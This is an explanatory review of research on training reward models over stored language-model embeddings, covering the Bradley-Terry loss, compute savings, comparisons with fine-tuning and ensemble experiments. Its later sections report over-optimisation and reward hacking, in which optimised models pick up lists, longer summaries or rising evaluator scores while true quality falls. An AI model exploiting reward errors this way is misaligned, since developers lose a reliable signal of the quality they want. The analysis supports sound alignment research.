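# Reward model research on fixed embeddings without GPUs

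## Reward models and the proposal to study them on stored embeddings

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and the score is meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for making language models more useful as assistants. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human judgements about which responses are better and train a reward model on them. Third, the language model produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

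The reward model stands in for people because people cannot rate millions of responses. It makes errors, and optimizing a language model against it tends to exploit them, so much research goes into better training losses, better data and ways of combining several reward models. That research usually means training a language model of a few billion parameters many times over on graphics processors (GPUs). *Reusing Embeddings*, a position paper by Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), argues that much of this research can be done without GPUs. A language model represents any text internally as a vector of numbers, called an embedding. Sun and colleagues propose to compute the embeddings of a large stock of responses once, store them, and do reward model research with small models that take these fixed vectors as input and train on an ordinary processor in seconds. The main dispute is whether results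 found this way also hold for reward models in which the language model itself is trained.

### Learning a score from pairs

Annotators usually see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. To get from such choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rate chess players and sports teams. It makes the probability of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

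P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Training then looks for the reward function that makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. As Lambert sets it out, the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 if the model scores both responses equally, 0.13 if it scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response 2 points lower. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

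A response typically appears in only one comparison, whereas a football team plays many matches. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, a companion study to the position paper, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out that this is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response. The method is workable because the reward model predicts the score from features of the text, which the embedding supplies, much as an analyst might rate a new team from its line-up and budget.

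A full reward model and an embedding-based one both use such features. In the standard full design Lambert describes, a single linear layer on top of a language model takes the model's internal state at the last token (the last word or word fragment) and outputs one number. Training adjusts this layer and the language model beneath it, either by updating all of the language model's weights or by training a set of small added matrices, a technique called LoRA that needs fewer computing resources. In an embedding-based reward model, the language model stays fixed and only the small model on top is trained. A full reward model can therefore reshape its features to bring out whatever separates good responses from bad ones, while an embedding-based model can use only what the language model already encoded to predict text.

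Sun and colleagues use two small models. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network of three fully connected layers. It takes 2,048 numbers as input and has 256 units in each hidden layer, which gives 2,048 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 1 = 590,080 weights. The full reward models in the studies they cite have 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Their other small model is an ensemble of decision trees, fitted with the software library LightGBM.

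### Why the authors want to leave the language model alone

Sun and colleagues mainly object that reward model research is hard to reproduce. Repeating an experiment with a full reward model takes a GPU with a large memory and hours of training per run. The result depends on settings that are easy to get slightly wrong, and it can vary between runs even with the same settings. A group that can run each method only once cannot tell whether a better result came from the method or from chance. Sun and colleagues write that new results without systematic comparisons or repeated trials "may be unfounded". Small models on fixed embeddings take little enough compute to train many times, and they have fewer settings that are easy to get wrong. Every group can also start from identical inputs, which makes it easier to identify the source of an improvement.

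Other researchers have run into the same problems. Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that seemingly minor design choices can substantially change how reward models generalise. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes trouble reproducing scores on a benchmark for reward models, and links it to numerical quirks in language models that higher-precision arithmetic only partly fixes. Stored embeddings would at least keep these quirks constant, since everyone would work from the same file. *SparseRM*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, proposes a different kind of lightweight reward model, and also cites limited resources as an obstacle to training reliable reward models.

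Razin and colleagues' finding also gives a reason for caution about the proposal. If minor design choices matter that much, freezing the language model, a larger one, may matter too.

### The workflow, step by step

The prompts come from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset with two tasks, one about helpful responses and one about harmless ones. Each task has a little over 40,000 training prompts and 2,000 test prompts (41,876 and 2,273 for the harmless task, by the companion study's count). Each of three language models, Google's Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B and Meta's LLaMA3 8B, generates 10 responses to every training prompt and 500 to every test prompt. Each pairing of a model with a task, which Sun, Shen and Ton call a setting, therefore has about 400,000 training responses and a million test responses.

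Gemma 2B then converts each response, together with its prompt, into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. The result is an array of 40,000 × 10 × 2,048 numbers for training and one of 2,000 × 500 × 2,048 for testing. Together they hold about 2.9 billion numbers, or 11.5 gigabytes at four bytes each, which fits on a laptop's disk but not always in its memory.

Next, an existing, openly available reward model, called the golden reward model, scores every response. The experiment uses these scores in place of true human preference, which gives the experimenter a known right answer for every response. No set of human labels could do this at the same scale. However, a small model that does well has learned to match the golden reward model's scores, and the experiment cannot show how closely those scores match human preferences.

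The golden scores would make perfect labels, and human labels are far from perfect. The experimenter therefore adds errors on purpose, and adds more of them where the choice is hard. For a pair whose golden scores differ by a gap Δr, the probability of a correct label is

P(correct) = σ(β × Δr)

where β stands for the skill of the simulated annotator. Take β = 1. If one response is a full point better than the other, the annotator picks it 73% of the time. If it is only 0.1 better, the figure is 52%, barely more than a coin toss. An annotator with β = 10 would get that second pair right 73% of the time. At β = 0 all labels are random, and as β grows they approach perfection. Sun, Shen and Ton work out the average for a simple case: if the scores of responses to a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then β = 1 yields about 67.5% correct labels. In the position paper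 the simulated error rates are about 45%, 40%, 30% and 5%, and the number of labelled pairs runs from 500 to 10,000.

This scheme is more realistic than flipping labels at random, but its simulated annotators follow exactly the model that the standard loss assumes. A preference that follows σ(β × Δr) is a Bradley-Terry preference, with β times the golden score as the reward. Real annotators may not follow this model. For instance, they can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no assignment of scores can reproduce.

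Training comes next and is the only step that changes between experiments. The MLP can learn from pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. LightGBM learns to classify single responses as winners or losers, and its output serves as the reward. Because the embeddings and golden scores already exist, the experimenter can draw new pairs or a new set of labelling errors with almost no extra computation. Ten responses to a prompt make 45 possible pairs, so 40,000 prompts give 1.8 million pairs, even without comparing responses to different prompts.

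The experimenter evaluates the reward model on the test responses with two measures. In best-of-500, the reward model scores all 500 stored responses to a prompt, and the experimenter looks up the golden score of the highest-scoring one. The average golden score over 2,000 prompts shows how much choosing responses with the reward model improves them, as measured by the golden model. The second measure, Spearman's rank correlation, compares the reward model's ranking of the responses with the golden ranking. A reward model that ranks most responses well but puts a bad one first can have a high rank correlation and a low best-of-500 score.

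This workflow uses a fixed set of text, so it suits best-of-N, which only selects among existing responses. Reinforcement learning is a poor fit because it changes the language model, which then produces new responses that have to be embedded and scored. Sun, Shen and Ton say that running reinforcement learning for each of their 12,000 experimental setups would have required too much computation, and they cite earlier work in which best-of-N outperformed it.

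### What it saves

Sun and colleagues timed four reward models on the same job, training on 10,000 samples and evaluating on 4,000. The GPU was a Tesla V100, a data-centre model from 2017.

| Reward model | CPU | V100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM on fixed embeddings | 8 seconds | not given |
| Three-layer MLP on fixed embeddings | 28 seconds | 33 seconds |
| GPT-2, trained as a full reward model | over 2 hours | 879 seconds |
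| Gemma 2B, trained with LoRA | not given | 4,755 seconds |

The MLP on a CPU is about 170 times as fast as Gemma 2B on the GPU, and LightGBM is nearly 600 times as fast. The MLP is too small to benefit from a GPU. The experiments ran on servers with 128 cores, so a typical CPU may be slower. In the companion study, a single run takes up to 30 minutes of core time, which is under a minute on such a server and would still be only about four minutes on an eight-core laptop.

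The saving in evaluation is larger. Suppose a researcher wants to test one new full reward model by best-of-500 on all three language models and both tasks. The reward model has to read

3 models × 2 tasks × 2,000 prompts × 500 responses = 6,000,000 responses

and each takes a forward pass through a network of billions of parameters. Sun and colleagues put this at more than 100 hours on a V100 for a model of Gemma 2B's size, and the researcher pays it again for every variant of the method and every repetition. With stored embeddings and golden scores, the small model gets through the million test responses of one setting in about a minute. Asking a commercial language model to judge the responses is no way out either. In Sun and colleagues' example, a much lighter test with 2,000 prompts per task and no best-of-500 costs 20 dollars per experiment with GPT-3.5, and the verdicts are of no use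 for the next experiment.

### Who needs the GPUs

A researcher can do this work without GPUs only if somebody else supplies the embeddings. Producing them requires generating the responses, scoring them with the golden reward model and embedding them, and each step runs a large network over 1.4 million responses per setting. The companion study reports that embedding takes about 16 hours on a V100 per setting. At that rate, embedding the responses for the position paper's six settings would take about 96 hours, roughly as long as a single best-of-500 evaluation of one full reward model, and generation and scoring would take additional time.

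Reusing the embeddings therefore soon saves more time than preparing them takes. The saving is much smaller for a single experiment. Gemma 2B takes 16 hours to embed 1.4 million responses, or about 24 per second. If each of the 14,000 samples in the timing test is a pair, embedding them takes around 20 minutes, while training and evaluating Gemma 2B with LoRA takes 79 minutes. This rough estimate suggests that someone who starts from raw text and wants one reward model would get it about four times faster with embeddings. The 170-fold saving applies only to later experiments, which reuse the embeddings.

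Sun and colleagues also argue that using embeddings for a reward model "imposes no additional computational overhead", because a language model already computes them as it writes. This is right in principle. A company could keep the internal vector that its model produced along with a response and feed it to a small reward model, without hosting a second large network. But in their own experiments, Sun and colleagues used Gemma 2B to embed responses written by Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B, so Gemma 2B had to read each response in a separate pass. These passes account for the 16 hours per setting.

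A reward model trained on the embeddings a language model produces while generating text works only for that language model, and needs training again when that model changes. Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B produce vectors of different lengths, and even vectors of equal length from two models would not represent text in the same way. Using Gemma 2B for all the embeddings avoids this problem and makes results comparable across the three models, but requires an extra pass. Sun and colleagues also consider customers who reach a language model over the internet, in which case the provider would also have to send the right vectors along with the text.

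The research proposal does not depend on the by-product argument, which concerns deployment. It does depend on stored embeddings, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their workflow is feasible only where embeddings exist for both the training and the test responses. They ask groups with GPUs to publish such datasets for groups without. They suggest that researchers have seldom treated generated responses as worth sharing because evaluating them with full reward models took nearly as much computation as producing them. They add that reuse saves electricity, and that their own datasets will not be enough because language models change so fast. The three models they used all date from 2024. They also concede that computation keeps getting cheaper, and that their position may hold only for a limited time.

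According to the position paper, its code is on GitHub and the datasets "will be made available". The companion study promises code, fine-tuned language models, responses, annotations and embeddings in one GitHub repository. Its conference version, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, links to that repository under the words "Code & Data". Anyone planning a study around the embeddings would need to check first that the repository contains the files for the setting they want. The position paper is a preprint, posted in a single version on 4 February 2025, and its entry in the dblp bibliography lists no conference or journal. The companion study, which uses the same workflow, was an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences.

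## Which approach gives the better reward model

Most developers train reward models end to end, including the language model. Sun and colleagues present the case for this practice as an alternative to their own view. In the 1990s, researchers classified text by choosing features by hand, such as counts of words and short phrases, and fitting a simple model to them. Neural networks replaced that approach in language, image recognition and many other fields, largely because they learn the features and the task at the same time. Language model developers do something similar when they pretrain on general text and then fine-tune for a particular task. Training a reward model on fixed embeddings skips the fine-tuning and goes back to fitting a simple model to ready-made features.

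Those features also serve to predict the next word rather than to separate a good answer from a slightly better one. If the embeddings don't record a difference between two responses that annotators care about, no small model can recover it, however many labels it gets. Sun and colleagues accept that current embeddings leave "significant room for improvement" and call for research on general-purpose embeddings made for reward modelling.

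The other argument for end-to-end training is that computing gets cheaper. Once anyone can afford to train a full reward model many times over, there is little reason to study a substitute, and Sun and colleagues concede that this limits how long their approach will be useful. How soon that happens depends on the size of the study. They trained 12,000 small models. At the 79 minutes that Gemma 2B needed in their timing test, training 12,000 full reward models would take nearly two years on one V100 and more than two months on a chip ten times as fast. For a study with 20 runs, cost is already little reason to avoid end-to-end training.

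### The same language model, frozen and fine-tuned

Sun and colleagues tested the two approaches against each other on the Helpful and Harmless tasks, with responses from all three language models and across the full range of label counts and simulated error rates. The MLP and LightGBM, both on Gemma 2B embeddings, competed with two full reward models, GPT-2 and Gemma 2B. The results appear as plots, without a table of scores, and Sun and colleagues describe the same pattern for all three sources of responses:

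- The embedding-based models beat GPT-2 in every condition, and their results varied less between runs.
- They matched or beat Gemma 2B when labels were few or very noisy.
- On Harmless they matched Gemma 2B throughout.
- On Helpful they fell behind Gemma 2B, which gained more from additional and cleaner labels.

The small models' win over GPT-2 is weaker evidence for fixed embeddings than it seems, because they used embeddings from Gemma 2B, a newer and larger language model that gave them better features. The comparison with Gemma 2B is more informative because the same language model is frozen in one case and trained in the other.

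It makes sense that freezing does well when labels are poor, because a label that is wrong 45% of the time carries very little information. If errors fell evenly on all pairs, 10,000 such labels would carry about as much information as 100 labels with a 5% error rate. A model with millions of adjustable weights can easily fit the errors, while a small model on fixed features is less able to. As the labels improve, that restriction starts to reduce accuracy. The difference between the two tasks may have a similar explanation, although Sun and colleagues do not test one. An embedding probably records whether a response refuses a dangerous request, because that is a coarse property, whereas helpfulness often depends on details.

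The trend on Helpful matters in practice because the experiment stops at 10,000 pairs, while the full Anthropic dataset has more than 100,000. Sun and colleagues call their own approach's performance "intermediate" and say it needs more research in settings where labels are plentiful and good.

### Two studies with a thousand labels

Later work reports measurements, mostly under conditions that favour fixed embeddings. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) studies how best to enlarge a set of only 1,000 preference pairs. The usual way is to have a language model write more responses and an existing reward model label them. The paper's method, LENS, creates new embeddings instead of new text. A small network compresses each embedding from 4,096 numbers to 16, and a second network expands the 16 numbers back into an embedding. Adding a little random noise to the 16 numbers before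 expanding them produces a new embedding close to the original, which keeps the original's label as preferred or rejected.

Each reward model, trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, picked the best of 16 responses, and a golden reward model scored the picks. The two datasets were Anthropic's HH and TL;DR, which consists of summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the average golden scores with the original 1,000 pairs and with the data enlarged eightfold.

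| Reward model and added data | HH, original | HH, 8× | TL;DR, original | TL;DR, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, new text | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| LoRA, new text | 1.28 | 1.61 | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| MLP on fixed embeddings, new text | 1.43 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| MLP on fixed embeddings, LENS | 1.43 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |

With the original pairs, the MLP is slightly behind full fine-tuning on one dataset and slightly ahead on the other. Tao and colleagues repeated the comparison with six base models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, and full fine-tuning led on all six, by 0.02 to 0.06. The LENS scores vary by 0.03 to 0.12 over three runs, so any one of these gaps could be chance, but six in the same direction probably aren't. When both approaches learn from the same enlarged set of texts, full fine-tuning does better on both datasets. Sun and colleagues also found, on Helpful,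 that the fine-tuned model gains more from additional data.

LENS reports the opposite result, with an MLP on embeddings beating the fine-tuned model, and it cut the total running time from 5.2 hours to 0.4 on one A100 GPU. However, the MLP's training data included synthetic embeddings, which the fine-tuned model can't use because it takes text as input. The result therefore shows a practical advantage of embeddings, that new training data takes little compute to generate, but it doesn't show which approach learns more from the same pairs. The gain also depended heavily on how the synthetic embeddings were generated. Adding noise directly to the embeddings barely helped, and drawing new ones from a simple Gaussian lowered the HH score to 0.94.

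SparseRM, Liu and colleagues' reward model, also learns from about 1,000 labelled pairs. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning, such as negation or untrue remarks. Liu and colleagues pick the 128 directions whose activity is most characteristic of preferred responses and the 128 most characteristic of rejected ones. They measure how far each response's vector points along these 256 directions, and a small network turns the measurements into a score. SparseRM has 0.13 million trainable parameters, while the LoRA-tuned reward models they compared it with have 39 to 108 million.

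On Gemma-2-9B, SparseRM picked the preferred response in 94.4% of pairs on a safety dataset, 90.2% on adversarial prompts and 93.6% on questions that invite common falsehoods. It had the highest accuracy of all the models on the last set and beat most of them on the other two. But a plain reward head on the same internal vectors, without the autoencoder, scored 94.7%, 90.3% and 93.6%, so the vectors already held the information needed. Even a version with randomly chosen directions reached 88% to 93%. The responses in these pairs seem easy to tell apart, so the results only weakly test whether freezing loses information.

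Liu and colleagues then used each reward model to filter a language model's own responses before training it further. The plain head did as well as the standard LoRA-tuned reward model on the safety data (78.7% for both), and slightly better on the adversarial prompts (59.5% against 59.3%) and on truthfulness (64.9% against 62.5%). SparseRM did better still, by 0.3 to 1.2 points, which Liu and colleagues attribute to features that generalize better to responses unlike the training data. With about 1,000 test examples, differences of this size could be due to chance.

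A frozen language model does not guarantee a usable reward model. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a head of about a million parameters on a frozen, heavily compressed Llama model with 1 billion parameters. After training on 8,000 pairs, it ranked only 60–61% of those same pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper has no fine-tuned version for comparison, so the cause could be the freezing, the compression, the small model or the labels.

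### Why the layer matters

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer rewrites the vector that represents each token. Researchers can take the embedding from any layer. They usually use the last, as Tao and colleagues did, but there is reason to expect an earlier layer to work better. The final layers convert information about the text into a prediction of the next token, which may make information about quality harder to extract. End-to-end training can fix this by changing the layers, but with a frozen model researchers can only choose a different layer.

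Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, measured how much that choice matters in models that process images as well as text. Their reward model averages the vectors of a response's tokens at one layer, then takes a weighted sum of the average's entries. For the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, it has 2,048 trainable weights. The training pairs need no annotators, since most consist of an image caption and a corrupted copy in which, for example, a red fence becomes blue.

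In every model, the best layer was below the last one, by 4 layers in the 2B model, 6 in the 4B model, and 12 in the 8B and 32B models. On the 4B model, moving from the last layer to the best one raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3% on the main categories of the benchmark that Li and colleagues used to choose the layer. On a second benchmark, which they did not use to choose it, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 68.0%. Liu and colleagues also used a layer below the last in their text-only models, layer 13 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B. Comparisons that use the last layer, such as the one by Tao and colleagues, may therefore understate what fixed embeddings can do.

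This finding is awkward for shared datasets, because whoever computes the embeddings also picks the layer for everyone else. Storing all 18 layers of Gemma 2B would increase the storage per setting from 11.5 gigabytes to about 200. A quick test on stored vectors also can't always be trusted to find the right design. In Li and colleagues' quick tests, using only the last token's vector worked best for three of the four model sizes, but in the one full training run that checked this, it scored 7.5 points lower than averaging did.

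Li and colleagues also compared freezing with full fine-tuning, using the 2B model and the same 15,000 curated preference pairs. On the first benchmark, the frozen version scored 57.7% and the fine-tuned version 68.6%, even though the frozen one read from the better layer. This is the clearest advantage for end-to-end training in any of these studies. Training the frozen model on 15,000 damaged captions instead raised its score to 67.3%, nearly matching the fine-tuned model. On the second benchmark, after items that overlapped with the curated training data were removed, this frozen model scored 74.7% and the fine-tuned one 72.7%, a difference too small to be meaningful with 921 items.

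Fine-tuning did not gain a clear lead with larger models either. It caught up with the frozen version on the first benchmark only at 8B and above. On the second, it trailed at 32B, though Li and colleagues stopped that run after 150 of 400 planned steps. Their results also support the claim that small models have few sensitive settings, since choosing among 540 combinations of training settings changed benchmark accuracy by 0.03 percentage points.

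Higher benchmark accuracy did not mean better selection, however. Li and colleagues trained another frozen head on a language model's own correct and incorrect outputs. It was less accurate on the second benchmark, at 61.5% against 67.9%, but when it chose among 16 captions, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell by 5.1 points compared with the model's default output. The heads trained on damaged captions brought no improvement. The automatic check used to detect absent objects also supplied some of the training labels, which favours this head. Even so, the result is a reason to prefer tests like best-of-500, which measure selection directly.

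### Fine-tuning a smaller model

Another way to reduce computation is to keep end-to-end training but shrink the language model. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) fine-tuned ModernBERT, which reads text in both directions and fills in missing words instead of continuing text. Three 400-million-parameter versions, specialised in chat, reasoning and safety respectively, averaged 86.4% on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 91.0% for a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The reasoning specialist scored slightly higher than the large model on reasoning (91.2% against 90.6%), but the chat specialist scored much lower on chat (78.8% against 89.7%). A single small model trained for all three areas scored only 75.6%.

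These scores are not strictly comparable, because Pan's models take both responses as input and pick the better one, whereas RewardBench normally has a reward model score each response separately. Pan's format also makes selection more work, since finding the best of 500 responses takes at least 499 comparisons, each processing two responses. Still, the results suggest that GPT-2, which dates from 2019, was a weak representative of small fine-tuned models in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

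Small models of this kind save computation mainly in use, where Pan estimates a hundredfold reduction compared with leading reward models. They save less in research, because every experiment still requires training a language model and running it on every test response. The number of frozen layers also varies between models, since Pan's search for good settings left 26 of the chat specialist's 28 layers frozen, but only 7 of the safety specialist's.

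For someone who needs the most accurate reward model and has tens of thousands of clean labels, the evidence favours fine-tuning. A researcher who wants to know whether a new loss function beats an old one can't learn that from the accuracy gap. In Tao and colleagues' HH experiment, full fine-tuning led the MLP by 0.06 at the start and by 0.20 after new text had made the dataset eight times as large. Both improved at every step, so a researcher using either one would have concluded that the extra data helps. Two kinds of reward model could also have the same average accuracy but give different results on which loss function is better.

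## The argument for transfer and the ensemble experiment

Sun and colleagues' proposal depends on transfer, meaning that a finding made with embedding-based reward models also holds for full reward models. They do not set out the argument for transfer in steps, but it seems to run like this:

1. A full reward model consists of a representation, which turns text into a vector, and a scoring head, which turns the vector into a number.
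2. Many open questions in reward modelling concern the labels, the loss function or the way of combining several models' scores, and not the representation.
3. If all the methods in a comparison use the same representation, any difference in the results comes from the methods.
4. A method that wins on fixed embeddings will therefore also win in full reward models.

The claim about architecture is uncontroversial. Using the same representation throughout is an ordinary experimental control, and Sun and colleagues count it among the advantages of their approach.

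The conclusion still doesn't follow, because in a full reward model the method also changes the representation. Suppose the score is r(x) = w · f(x), where f is the language model, with weights θ, and w is a linear scoring head. For a pair in which annotators chose A over B, one training step with the Bradley-Terry loss moves the weights in these directions:

head: (1 − p) × (f(A) − f(B))

language model: (1 − p) × the gradient of w · (f(A) − f(B)) with respect to θ

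Here p is the probability that the reward model currently assigns to the annotators' choice. The factor 1 − p comes from the loss, so a different loss changes both updates. With fixed embeddings, training changes only the head's weights.

An effect can therefore grow in a full reward model. A loss that gives less weight to suspicious labels protects only the head when the embeddings are fixed, but in a full model it also keeps labelling errors out of the features. An effect can also shrink or vanish, for instance if a method compensates for a weakness in the embeddings that end-to-end training would repair. We can't work out algebraically how often this happens. One way to find out is to retest, on fixed embeddings, a question already answered with full reward models. Sun and colleagues did this with ensembles.

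### Ensembles and over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a language model's responses keep scoring higher on a reward model while their true quality levels off or falls. Selection makes this likely, because the reward model often overrates the highest-scoring response out of thousands. An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, should be harder to exploit, because if one model overrates a response, the others may not.

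Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with full reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. A golden reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences, and in one version of the data they flipped 25% of the labels. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The seed determined the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores in three ways:

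- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the five scores.

Suppose the ensemble members give one response the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another response 1.5. The first response has the higher mean, 2 to 1.5. The second scores higher under the worst-case rule, 1.5 to 1, and under uncertainty weighting with a penalty weight of 0.5, 1.5 to 0. These two rules are conservative in the sense that disagreement among the members lowers a response's score.

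In best-of-12,500 with the 44-million-parameter models, ensembles improved the final golden score over single reward models by about 30% when the labels were clean and by about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. Averaging over-optimised with the noisy labels, but the two conservative rules did not. Coste and colleagues also used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The conservative rules reduced over-optimisation under PPO, and eliminated it when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

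An ensemble of full reward models takes a lot of memory. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) therefore put three linear scoring heads on one shared language model of 1.3 billion parameters, trained them together, and used the lowest score. When evaluated under PPO with a 6.7-billion-parameter golden reward model, this worked about as well as three separate reward models, whereas PPO over-optimised a single reward model. The heads already share a representation, although training still adapts it to the task.

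### Twelve thousand small models

For their version, Sun and colleagues averaged the scores of ten MLPs, or of ten LightGBM models, all trained on stored embeddings. The size of the experiment follows from its design:

2 model types × 2 tasks × 3 language models × 4 error rates × 5 label counts = 240 settings

240 settings × 5 repetitions × 10 members = 12,000 models

Training and evaluating the 6,000 LightGBM models took 4.9 hours on a 128-core server, or about 3 seconds per model. The 6,000 MLPs took 17.3 hours, or about 10 seconds per model. Coste and colleagues used about 700 hours on an A100 GPU just to generate and score the responses for best-of-12,500 on 1,000 prompts.

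The ensembles performed significantly better than single models. The gain shrank when only about 5% of the labels were wrong, and LightGBM generally gained more than the MLP. Sun and colleagues conclude that they verified the main findings of both earlier papers.

That conclusion is too strong, because a higher score does not by itself show less over-optimisation. To show over-optimisation, an experimenter has to increase N and check whether the golden score of the selected responses starts to fall. It may not fall by N = 500, since Coste and colleagues went up to 12,500 and still found over-optimisation hard to observe without label noise. The stored data would at least allow the check up to 500, because one set of 500 scored responses can be used to estimate the result for every smaller N.

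Sun and colleagues also don't describe how the ten members of an ensemble differ. Different starting weights would be enough to make the MLPs differ. LightGBM with default settings does no random sampling of rows or features, so ten models fitted to the same data would be identical and averaging them would change nothing. Since the LightGBM ensembles did improve on the single model, their members were presumably trained on different data. If each member was trained on its own sample of labelled pairs, the ensemble used more labels in total than the single model, which may explain part of the gain.

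### Averaging and conservative modelling

Sun and colleagues attribute the gains to "conservative modeling approaches" and not to the scaling laws of language models, by which larger reward models over-optimise less. They are right to rule out scale, because every ensemble member used the same embeddings. Coste and colleagues had already found that ensembles help at all three of their model sizes.

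The conservative part of the explanation doesn't fit the experiment, because Sun and colleagues averaged the scores. Coste and colleagues state that the mean "is not a conservative optimization technique". If one ensemble member greatly overrates a response, the average goes up.

A simpler explanation is that averaging cancels random errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply a standard formula to the error of an averaged score:

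variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

J is the number of members, σ² the variance of each member's error, and ρ the average correlation between the errors of two members. With ten members and uncorrelated errors, the variance falls to 10% of a single model's. At a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to 55%, and at 0.9 only to 91%. This would explain both of Sun and colleagues' observations. Cleaner labels leave less random error for averaging to cancel, and decision trees tend to change more than neural networks when the training data changes, so averaging can help them more.

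Averaging reward models can also reduce over-optimisation without a penalty for disagreement between them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves this for reward models that are independent of each other and correct on average. When a language model is optimised against the mean of n such models, the loss in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The paper leaves open what happens when the reward models share a bias.

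The experimental results are consistent with this, at least for best-of-N. With 44-million-parameter reward models and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues' ensembles picked a better response than a single model on 57.8% of prompts with the mean, 58.3% with the worst-case rule and 58.2% with uncertainty weighting. Afrin and Shihab had five evaluator models choose among 32 answers to school maths problems, and none of the other rules they tried selected clearly better answers than the plain average. Their test used only 120 problems and a language model that got just 3% of its answers right, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

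Sun and colleagues could check their explanation in minutes, because their workflow already produces ten scores for every response, and taking the minimum instead of the average requires no new training.

### When all members share one embedding

Full reward models can differ because of their fine-tuning or because they started from different pretrained language models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much each matters. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 models in each group had nearly the same accuracy.

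They built ensembles of five members, taken either from one pretraining run or from five separate runs, and scored the results with a larger T5 reward model. The table shows ensembles that average their members' scores. The percentages are how often the selected response beat one from the language model before optimisation. The reinforcement learning rows give the larger reward model's average score with the weakest penalty for moving away from the original language model.

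| Test | Single reward model | Ensemble from one pretraining run | Ensemble from five pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpful dialogue, best of 32, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning, 770M | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning, 3B | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles from several pretraining runs did better overall than ensembles from a single run. In best-of-64 on summaries, more than half of the ensemble's gain came from varying the pretraining. In reinforcement learning, varying the pretraining made a large difference for the 770-million-parameter models and almost none for the largest ones.

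Reward models from the same pretraining run tend to make the same errors. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Other reward models from the same pretraining run gave those picks an average of 2.63, and reward models from different runs gave them 2.35.

Members trained on one stored embedding have even more in common than members fine-tuned separately, because fine-tuning changes each model's representation a little. If the embedding makes a long, evasive answer look like a thorough one, all ten members receive the same misleading vector. Sun and colleagues' experiment can therefore show that ensembles help, which agrees with the results for full reward models, but not whether ensembles from several pretraining runs help more, or how much more. How well combining scores works depends partly on the representation.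 *UMM-RM* (2025) cites further evidence of this from an earlier comparison, in which ensembles of LoRA-tuned reward models resisted over-optimisation better than ensembles of linear heads.

Varying the pretraining doesn't remove all shared errors either. After reinforcement learning against Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble for helpfulness, about half of the responses contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar failure with four evaluators from different developers, one of which was the language model being trained. The average score they gave kept rising while the model's accuracy on maths problems fell.

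Afrin and Shihab prove that such errors cannot be detected from the members' scores alone. If all members overrate a response by one point, their scores are exactly what they would be if the response really were one point better. In one of their tests, four evaluators were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. The fixed-embedding workflow, however, includes a golden score for every response. Once the scores are on a common scale, a researcher can subtract the golden score from each member's score and calculate the correlation between the errors directly.

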